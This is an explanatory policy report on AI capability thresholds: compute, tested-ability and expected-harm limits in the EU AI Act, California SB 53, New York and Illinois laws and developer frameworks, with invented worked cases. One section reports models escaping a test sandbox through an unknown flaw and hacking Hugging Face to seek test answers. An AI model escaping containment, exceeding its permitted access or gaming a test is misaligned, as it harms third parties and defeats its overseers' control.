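# Capability thresholds in AI rules: how to set them, test against them and decide when they are crossed

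## What a capability threshold is and which AI rules contain one

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a rule's consequences take effect. For example, a regulator might require stronger security for a model once it can give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. The European Union, three US states and more than a dozen AI developers have adopted rules that contain such thresholds or stand-ins for them. The usual aim is to put heavy duties on the few systems that could do very great harm and leave the rest alone. California's legislators gave that reason in SB 53, their 2025 law on advanced models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, records their wish to follow the most advanced research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

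Few legal thresholds name an ability directly. Legislators have mostly set them by the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before training starts, whereas the model's abilities can be observed only once it exists. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the definition in the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The Act's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations. Computation serves as a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for what legislators want to regulate. It is a weak proxy, and Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the European Commission's own description of it as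 an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

### Bans, permissions and triggers

Some rules ban anything above a threshold. A driver with more than the legal amount of alcohol in the blood may not drive, and can't get an exemption by filing a form or paying a fee. A cap-based permission allows an activity as long as a measured quantity stays under a ceiling. In many places, for example, a householder may build a garden shed without planning permission if it is lower than a certain height. A trigger is a threshold that starts duties, such as testing or reporting, without forbidding anything. For example, a shop whose yearly sales pass a set figure must register for sales tax but may keep selling.

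The alcohol limit and the shed rule differ in what happens above the line and in who has to prove which side of it a case falls on. A shed over the height limit is not unlawful as such, but the householder has to apply for permission and may well get it. The police usually have to show that a driver was over the limit, whereas a householder who relies on the exemption should be able to show that the shed is under it. This hardly matters for sheds, which are easy to measure. Measurements of AI systems are much rougher, so it can matter a great deal who has to prove which side of the line a model falls on. A wrong measurement under a trigger leads to an unnecessary report or a missing one, while under a ban it can keep a harmless product off the market or let a dangerous one onto it.

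### The six parts of a threshold rule

Whichever job the line does, a complete rule has six parts:

- the quantity, meaning what someone counts or scores (training FLOP, the share of test tasks a model solves, a company's revenue);
- the object measured, which may be a model alone, a model together with tools such as a web browser, or the developer;
- the value at which the consequence begins;
- the test method that produces the number;
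- the decider, the person or body whose reading counts;
- the consequence.

The legal alcohol limit for drivers has all six parts: alcohol in the breath or blood, the driver, a figure in the law, an approved meter, the police and then a court, and the loss of the driving licence. AI rules often state the value exactly but are much less precise about the other parts.

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 count computation differently. The European definition covers only floating-point operations, while SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", so it also includes training done in whole-number arithmetic. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 111*, the total includes computation used for any activity meant to improve a model before release, such as pre-training (the first and usually longest stage of training), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by another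 model). SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data.

It can also be hard to identify what a threshold applies to, because developers release families of related models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a smaller and more efficient variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model behind it met the test, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). New York has changed what its threshold measures. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, classed a company as a "large" developer based on the computation it used. An amendment replaced that test with yearly revenue above $500 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE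 Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A company with a very large training run but little revenue therefore avoids the heavier duties, although its model may be as capable as any other.

A threshold's value need not be a fixed number. The EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This is a true capability threshold, and it rises with each stronger model. The Act's 10^25 figure only creates a presumption that a model has reached it.

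### Thresholds in force or enacted

The table shows the six parts for four laws and three frontier frameworks. A frontier framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. The framework details come from *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Companies revise their frameworks, and the table describes these three as of June 2025.

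| Rule | Quantity | Object measured | Value | Test method | Decider | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training computation, as a presumption of high-impact capabilities | General-purpose AI model | More than 10^25 FLOP | Provider's estimate; provider may offer evidence that the model's capabilities are lower | European Commission | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risks; fines |
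| California SB 53 (since January 1, 2026) | Training computation; yearly revenue | Model; developer with its affiliates | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million | Developer's own count | Developer; Attorney General can sue | All: transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days. Above the revenue line: publish and obey a framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | As California | As California | As California | Developer's own count | Developer; office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General can sue | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; above the revenue line, also a filed disclosure statement |
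| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As California | As California | As California | Developer's own count; yearly outside audit of compliance | Developer; state emergency agency; Attorney General can sue | As New York, plus the audit |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Ability that could enable extreme harm | Model, before added safeguards | "Capability Thresholds", in words | Company's capability assessment | OpenAI | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
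| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | As OpenAI | As OpenAI | "Capability Thresholds", in words, with risk measured from a fixed 2023 baseline | Company's capability assessment | Anthropic | "Required Safeguards", checked in a separate assessment |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | As OpenAI | As OpenAI | "Critical Capability Levels", in words | Company's capability assessment | Google | Security and deployment measures, some of them recommendations to the whole industry |

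The European law also has a lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider then has some duties, including copyright compliance. The duties on systemic risk start at 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times higher. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, and full enforcement starts in August 2026. A model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP would exceed both European thresholds but none of the American ones.

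The three state laws share most of their text. Illinois's governor signed the newest in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law's threshold definitions "materially identical" to those of California and New York. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

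In every law in the table, crossing the threshold triggers obligations, and none of the laws bans a model for what it can do. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest to a ban. It prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same clause. But New York's statute requires the statement to list names, addresses, owners and contact persons, which a developer can provide regardless of what its model can do.

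American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this light touch and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. One worry is that a trigger lets the company that built a dangerous model decide whether to release it. The state laws partly address this by requiring a developer whose model passes 10^26 operations, and whose revenue passes $500 million, to write down its own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and to obey the framework that contains them. In California, each violation can cost the developer up to $1 million, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The company therefore sets the capability threshold, while the legislature sets the amount of computation and the scale of harm.

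How much the statutes bind a developer depends on how it words its thresholds. A developer could comply easily by setting them high or leaving them vague. The statutes offer some checks. The developer must make its framework public, review it every year, and publish a reason for any material change within 30 days. Illinois also requires an auditor's report, which, according to Latham & Watkins' summary, covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and how good its internal controls are. The summary doesn't list any requirement for the auditor to judge whether the thresholds are set at a sensible level.

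The frameworks use two thresholds in sequence. The first, which the Frontier Model Forum calls an "enabling capability threshold", is an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without further safeguards. Reaching it triggers a closer risk assessment. The second is a threshold for acceptable training or deployment, at which the developer judges whether its added safeguards are good enough to go on. A model that fails there should stay unreleased until the safeguards improve, so for the company's staff the second threshold is closer to a ban, though one the company imposes on itself.

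In June 2025 all three companies also kept some room to relax their safeguards if rivals lacked them. OpenAI could do so if another developer had released a similar system without comparable protection, provided OpenAI confirmed that the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully rise, announced the change and stayed more protective than that rival. Anthropic had a comparable clause and promised to push for regulation if it relaxed its safeguards this way. Google wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The Forum's argument for such clauses is that a fixed standard handicaps careful developers when others use weaker safeguards. Its argument against them is "risk creep", in which several models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but can together add a lot.

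### An invented case: model M under rule R

Rule R and model M are invented examples, simple enough to follow through each step of setting a limit and applying it.

Rule R is a cap-based permission. It lets a developer release a model without a licence if the developer trained it with less than 10^26 FLOP and the model solves fewer than 20% of 80 sealed expert cyber tasks, which means at most 15. "Sealed" means that the developer has not seen the tasks beforehand.

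The facts about model M are these:

- It has 2×10^11 active parameters. A parameter is a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output; the active ones are those the model uses on any given piece of text.
- It saw 4×10^13 tokens in training. A token is a word or a fragment of one, the unit in which a language model processes text.
- It then had 2×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well.
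- It learned partly from the outputs of a larger model, T. Developers call this distillation.
- T has no licence, and its own training took 3×10^26 FLOP, three times R's ceiling. Generating the outputs for M took another 10^25 FLOP.

It is unclear how much computation M's training took, because R gives no formula and two of the figures are counts of parameters and tokens. It is also unclear whether the total includes the 10^25 FLOP that T used to write training material, or any of the 3×10^26 FLOP used to train T. A stricter drafter might say that only the cyber tasks matter and that computation shouldn't be counted at all.

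R does not specify whether M can use tools on the tasks, how many attempts it gets, or how hard the testers must try to draw out its full ability. If M solves 14 tasks, that may not show that it belongs below the threshold, because it may only have been unlucky on two. T raises a different problem. R governs release, and T may never have left its developer's computers, so it is unclear whether building T broke R, or whether any breach would carry over to M. If M meets one condition and fails the other, someone has to decide whether that is a small violation or a complete one, and R does not specify who.

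## Choosing what to limit: computing power, tested ability or expected harm

Rule R limits both the computation that went into a model and the model's score on cyber tasks. It could have limited only one of these, or it could have limited expected harm instead, which is the damage a model might do, weighted by its likelihood. The choice affects how early anyone can know that a model exceeds the limit.

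| | Training computation | Tested ability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Arithmetic done in training | Tasks the model completes under stated conditions | Likelihood and size of the damage that follows from the model |
| When someone can know it | Before training, as a plan; afterwards, as a count | Partly during training, from unfinished versions; fully only afterwards | After testing, and then only as a forecast |
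| Who can check it | The developer, or an auditor with records of chip use | The developer, or outside testers with access to the model | Nobody directly; experts can review the estimate |
| How it fails | Better methods get the same ability from less arithmetic | Weak tests miss abilities, and testing can itself be dangerous | Estimates depend on guesses about users and attackers |

### Counting the computation in model M

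Developers estimate the computation in a training run with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

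The invented model M has 2×10^11 active parameters and was trained on 4×10^13 tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (2×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 4.8×10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning took another 2×10^25, for a total of 6.8×10^25. California's definition includes reinforcement learning, as the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* confirms. M is therefore at almost seven times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about two thirds of California's 10^26. It also meets the computation half of rule R, unless R's regulator adds the computation of M's teacher, T.

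The formula is approximate. For example, it leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. But an error of 20% in either direction would not move M across either threshold.

An outsider can check the total from the hardware. Suppose that M's developer rented 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and kept them busy at 40% of that speed. Together they would do 8×10^18 operations per second and reach 6.8×10^25 in about 98 days. The company that supplied the chips would know how many it rented out and for how long. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made cloud companies identify their customers, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). SB 53 instead relies on the developer's own count.

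### Why a fixed number decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, through better model designs, training data and training methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to predict text at a given level of accuracy halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, training becomes roughly 3 times as efficient each year, with a range of about 2 to 5 times.

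Other estimates are far higher. Aaron Scher argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the computation needed to match an earlier model's ability may fall 60-fold in a year. Companies that follow can copy known methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, so one would expect the computation needed to catch up to fall faster than the computation needed for a given level of text prediction. The catch-up rate is also the relevant one for a fixed legal threshold, since legislators want to know how little computation someone needs to reach a level they once thought dangerous.

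Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments on the main improvements of 2012 to 2023 and found that much of the gain depended on the scale of training. A developer with a small budget may therefore have gained much less than one with a large budget.

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because it worries about what a model trained with that much computation can do. If efficiency improves threefold each year, then after two years the same ability takes a ninth of the computation, about 1.1×10^25 FLOP. A developer who stays just under the unchanged limit can by then build a model that would have needed about 9×10^26 FLOP when the legislature set the threshold. If efficiency improves sixtyfold each year, the computation needed for the same ability falls by a factor of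 3,600 in two years, to about 2.8×10^22 FLOP. That is below the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, at which a model starts to count as general-purpose.

At the slower rate, Model M, with 6.8×10^25 FLOP, would match the worrying model if its developer trained it about four months after the legislature set the line. At the faster rate, training it about five weeks after would be enough.

Besides efficiency gains, a threshold on training FLOP also decays because a finished model can often do more when its user gives it tools or lets it work on a problem for longer. None of that computation counts as training, so the threshold treats a model the same whether it answers at once or works for a week.

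But training runs are also growing. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown by 4 to 5 times a year. If that continued, a fixed threshold would cover more models every year, including unremarkable ones. A legislator in 2025 could therefore reasonably have expected a threshold of 10^26 operations to become too strict.

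This doesn't seem to have happened for at least one leading developer. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the company's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, most of Anthropic's recent models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, even though the law was written with Anthropic, among other companies, in mind. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer as long as it had trained, or begun to train, one model above that threshold, but the duty to publish a transparency report before release applies model by model.

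McCandlish's statement is weak evidence in some respects. He gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders can't tell which side of the threshold any of them falls on. He also didn't explain how Anthropic counts, which could matter a lot because several models may share one large first stage of training, and a company could count that stage toward each of them or only toward the first. No outside body has checked the figures. Still, he was describing his own company's models, and I would not expect errors in a rough count to move most of them from well over the threshold to under it, though they could do so for models close to it.

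### SB 53 and the Hugging Face intrusion

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could hack with their safety filters switched off. The models were in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to the test.

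California's new law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. There are two possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

The models may have been below the computing threshold. SB 53's reporting duty covers only incidents involving a developer's frontier models, so a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP falls outside it, whatever the model does. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model among those involved, but KQED's account doesn't give the computing power used to train either, so this explanation is a guess.

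The threshold for reportable incidents is a much better documented reason. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's position that the intrusion did not meet it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the incidents that do. Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or a loss of control counts if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and nobody has shown damage near $1 billion.

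Deception is the only item on that list that might have applied. According to KQED, the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A lawyer could dispute this, since the statute exempts evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behavior, and OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking. The models had instructions to hack but none to leave their environment. Even if that argument succeeded, the state would have had to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

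The state's own review includes incident reporting in a wider programme of mandatory standards, independent oversight, emergency shutdowns and limits on AI that designs its own successors. Newsom commissioned the review after the summer's attacks, and the California Government Operations Agency published it in November 2026 as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the review calls for wider disclosure rules, which would cover losses of control such as the Hugging Face intrusion. The time limit for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

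The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) does not include a new compute threshold among its main recommendations, and CalMatters' longer list does not include one either. The governor's announcement promises baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", whereas UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes standards for major developers of advanced models. The legislature would have to define which developers those are. If it kept the 10^26 definition and lowered only the threshold for reportable incidents, a repeat of the intrusion by a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP would still go unreported.

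In August 2026, OpenAI proposed that SB 53 also require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general sued the company in November, but under public nuisance and unfair competition laws, neither of which depends on how much computation a model used.

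### The case for computation lines

Defenders of computing-power thresholds mostly accept that computing power is a poor proxy. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that it is still the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look, because it correlates with ability, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can verify it. They do not want regulators to use computing power alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

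The Hugging Face intrusion strengthens the point about timing. OpenAI's models did the damage during a test of their abilities, while one of them was still unreleased. A rule that applies only after a test has shown a dangerous ability would have taken effect too late. A computing-power threshold could have required better isolation before the first test, if the models were above it.

Thresholds based on computing power also spare small developers, who can tell from their budgets that they are far below 10^26 FLOP and don't need to hire anyone to test their models. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies. A California Assembly analysis says legislators removed models below the computing threshold from the bill to address opponents' concerns.

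Sparing small developers is a sound aim only while they can't build dangerous models. The California Legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, warning that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. At a rate of 3 times a year, that may be some way off for the most dangerous abilities, but at 60 times a year it could happen before a legislature can amend the law. The statute provides for yearly recommendations on its definitions, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

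Newsom made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a focus on the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". According to a California Assembly analysis, that bill combined a computing threshold of 10^26 operations with a training-cost threshold of $100 million. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the computing threshold but drops the cost condition. His objection applies to both bills, though a false sense of security does less harm in a law that mostly collects information than in one that the public takes for a safety guarantee.

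### Testing for the ability itself

Unlike a limit on training computation, a limit on tested ability doesn't become outdated as training gets more efficient. If model M solves 20 of rule R's 80 cyber tasks, it is over the limit whether its training took 10^26 FLOP or a thousandth of that. A limit on tested ability also gives developers a reason to remove the dangerous ability, while a limit on computation only encourages them to train with less.

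A threshold based on tested ability requires somebody to build the test, keep it secret and run it well. Poor testing makes a model look safer than it is. The developer usually knows the model best, but it benefits from a low score. Outside testers need access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards off. A developer also can't know the result when it decides whether to spend a large sum on training, though it can test unfinished versions during training.

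Ability is also only part of what makes a model dangerous. Two models with the same score can carry very different risks if one has strong safeguards and anyone can download and alter the other. A limit on ability treats them alike unless the rule also covers how people will get access.

### Limits on expected harm

A limit on expected harm would take those differences into account. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) set out the case for such a limit in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold directly defines how much risk is too much. For example, it might forbid a model that raises the yearly chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold, because people object to a model's ability to write attack code due to the harm that may follow.

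Other industries set limits on expected harm. Aviation regulators expect aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can check a design against that figure because they have decades of flight records and can test parts until they break. AI developers have no comparable record, and attackers change their methods in response to defences.

Suppose that 100 criminal groups would each try a billion-dollar cyberattack in a given year, and that model M raises each group's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.05%. M then raises the yearly chance of at least one successful attack by about 4 percentage points. If only 10 groups would try, the increase is 0.4 points. A limit of 1 point would therefore prohibit M in the first case but not the second, and a regulator cannot learn how many groups there are by testing M.

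Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend that companies state risk thresholds, use them to work out where capability thresholds should lie, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the acceptable level of risk, and that risk thresholds could play a more direct part if estimates improve. This approach seems right for now, because a guess about the number of attackers does less damage when a regulator makes it once, in public, than when a developer makes it anew for each model it wants to release.

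Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October 2026 that bases its threshold more directly on harm. According to a Politico report cited by Mother Jones, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The state laws already use almost the same figures, but to define the risks a developer must plan for rather than to limit what the government may do.

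Mother Jones considers the bill's threshold for harm very high, because the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and AI-powered fraud would not count. The magazine also objects that only the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development or internal use, and that the bill could override stronger state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

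The draft's wording is a bigger problem than its figures. As Politico describes it, the draft gives a size for the harm but no probability, so "foreseeable" could mean one chance in two or one in a thousand. "Imminent" makes it harder still to act before release, because months may pass before anyone misuses the model. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to 20,000 deaths within a few years would contribute to 20 deaths on average, yet a court might well find that the risk is not imminent. The Hugging Face intrusion was both a cyberattack and an evasion of controls, but its known damage was far below either figure. To block the models afterwards, the government would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen.

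California's November report proposes a looser standard for emergency shutdowns. According to UA.News, officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. Because a risk of losing control would be enough on its own, the state would not have to forecast a number of deaths. But officials would have to use more judgement, and developers would find the standard harder to predict.

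### Combining the limits

Most proposals now use computation to select models and other measures to judge them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Newsom convened, recommended computation as an easy first filter for finding developers that may need more scrutiny, alongside early risk evaluations and evidence about a model's effects once people use it. SB 53 partly works this way, since it uses a computation threshold to select the developers who must write their own capability thresholds.

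If a law uses computing power as a filter and requires tests only for models above 10^26 FLOP, M goes untested however dangerous it is, whereas the EU's limit of 10^25 would get it tested. Rule R instead requires a licence for any model that exceeds either of its two limits. It therefore covers a small model with a high score, but every developer who wants to avoid the licence has to run the 80 tasks, including a student whose model took a millionth of M's computation.

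A drafter could fix this with a floor, for example by exempting models under 10^23 FLOP from the test, but the floor would also become less effective over time. If the compute needed to match a given model fell by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could build the equivalent of today's 10^26 FLOP model under the floor in a little over six years. If it fell by a factor of 60 each year, that would take about 20 months.

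Perplexity might stay useful as a measure for longer. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to follow progress. A base model has finished only the first stage of training, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. Perplexity improves when a developer finds better methods as well as when it uses more computation. A regulator could also have it measured before the later stages of training begin. But it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds afterwards, and companies' figures would be comparable only if they all used the same sample of text and none of them had trained on it.

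A threshold can also apply to the developer. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with spending on research and development as one possible measure. A company that spends billions on AI research is likely to have powerful models, whatever each cost to train, and it may use them internally long before release. Such a threshold doesn't require counting FLOP, and it doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient.

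SB 53 uses company revenue only to narrow the law's reach. Legislators added a revenue threshold of $100 million to an earlier version to avoid over-burdening small start-ups, according to a California Assembly analysis, and later raised it to $500 million. The heavier duties apply only to companies that exceed this threshold and also have a model above 10^26 FLOP, so a very rich company without such a model has none of them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make as it puts the law into practice.

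A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, goes further towards regulating companies. Alongside the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, it lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, and more than 500 AI staff. It also has a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do, so size alone would not bring a company under the law.

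Company thresholds would simplify the case of model M if one company had trained both M and its teacher T, because the company's duties would cover both models and nobody would need to decide how much of T's training to count as part of M's. Company thresholds would not help if a start-up with ten employees had trained M on the outputs of someone else's T.

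## Wording a capability limit so that it can be tested

Whether a legislature or a company defines the dangerous ability, someone has to test for it, and the wording determines what the tester must do. Two competent testers could follow a phrase such as "significantly helps a novice make a known weapon" and run quite different experiments. One might give biology graduates a chatbot for an afternoon and mark their written plans, while the other might give school-leavers three months in a laboratory. To get comparable results, the drafter has to specify who gets the help, what they are trying to do, what they would use instead of the model, how much better they must do with it, and what time, money and equipment they have.

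### A biological example, step by step

The figures in this example are invented. In a real rule, specialists would have to choose them.

**Who is helped.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". That could cover both a second-year student and a technician with ten years of laboratory experience, and a model that greatly improves the student's chances of success may not improve the technician's at all. A tester could recruit from a narrower description, such as people with a bachelor's degree in a life science and less than six months of laboratory work.

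Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. The rule should state who picks these tasks and whether a volunteer must finish all of them. A volunteer who finishes four out of five might be unable to make the weapon, or might only need to hire someone for the last step.

A capability limit should state what a novice using the model is compared with. A novice without the model still has textbooks and search engines, and may have other AI models too. The drafter could, for example, choose to compare against a novice who has internet search with AI tools blocked.

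A capability limit can define the required gain as a ratio or in percentage points, and the choice can change which models cross it. Suppose that 4% of novices succeed with internet search and 10% succeed with the model, which is 2.5 times as many and a gain of 6 percentage points. In a second case, the figures are 40% and 60%, which is 1.5 times as many and a gain of 20 points. The model would cross a limit of "twice as likely to succeed" only in the first case, and a limit of a 10-point gain only in the second. Among 1,000 people who try, the model adds 60 successes in the first case and 200 in the second, so the limit in points follows the likely harm more closely.

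The drafter has to specify how much time, money and equipment people have for the task, whether they work alone, and which version of the model they use. The time allowed matters because eight weeks may be enough for a task that nobody finishes in two days.

With these choices made, the original phrase becomes something like this:

> A model exceeds the limit if the share of participants who complete all five stand-in tasks within eight weeks is at least 10 percentage points higher with the model than with internet search alone. Participants have a bachelor's degree in a life science and less than six months of laboratory experience. They work alone, with the same equipment and budget, and the model does not refuse their requests.

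A tester could design an experiment from this, although it would need enough participants to distinguish a 10-point gain from chance. The precise wording also narrows the limit to novices who work alone on five stand-in tasks, so a model that mostly helps groups of four, or people who have already hired a specialist, could stay under it. The drafter can reduce this problem by writing the original phrase into the rule as its purpose and requiring someone to check from time to time that the test still serves that purpose.

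### The 20% clause of rule R

The invented rule R sets a limit of 15 solved tasks out of 80. It has no baseline for measuring how much the model adds to what people could do without it. It also doesn't specify which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets, whether a person may help it, or what counts as solving a task.

The number of attempts allowed per task can by itself determine whether a model exceeds the limit. Suppose a model almost always solves 10 of the 80 tasks, has a 10% chance on each attempt at another 20, and never solves the other 50. With one attempt per task, it solves about 12 on average and usually stays within the limit. With ten attempts, its chance of solving each of those 20 tasks at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so it solves about 23 tasks in total, well above the limit.

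Whether to count success over one attempt or ten depends on the attacker. A criminal who can easily try again unnoticed needs only one success, so the count over ten attempts is closer to the real danger. If a failed attack would alert the defenders, the count over one attempt is more realistic.

R also treats all 80 tasks alike, so a model that solves the 16 easiest gets the same result as one that solves the 16 hardest. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes a method that takes difficulty into account. Testers group the tasks by difficulty, plot the success rate for each group, and find the difficulty at which success falls to a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%. Suppose a model succeeds on 95%, 70%, 30%, 12% and 4% of attempts at five rising levels of difficulty. The model can do level 4 if the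 chosen rate is 10%, but only level 2 if it is 50%. The drafter therefore has to write the rate into the rule, because otherwise the tester could change the result by choosing a different one.

A fuller version of R's clause might read:

> The developer may release the model without a licence if it fully solves at most 15 of the 80 tasks. The model must work without human help and without safeguards that make it refuse. It has a computer with standard security tools and ten attempts at each task, with 24 hours for each attempt.

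### What the companies' own thresholds leave open

The companies' frameworks are the main source of written descriptions of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels for each kind of risk. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

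Anthropic calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. The table gives the 2025 wordings that came before them. Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). For Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, the table paraphrases the company's September 2025 framework.

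| Threshold | Who is helped | To do what | Compared with | By how much | With what resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance | Open |
| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | An expert; or nobody, if the model runs the equipment | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological one | Open | Enough to "enable" it | Tools and equipment, not specified |
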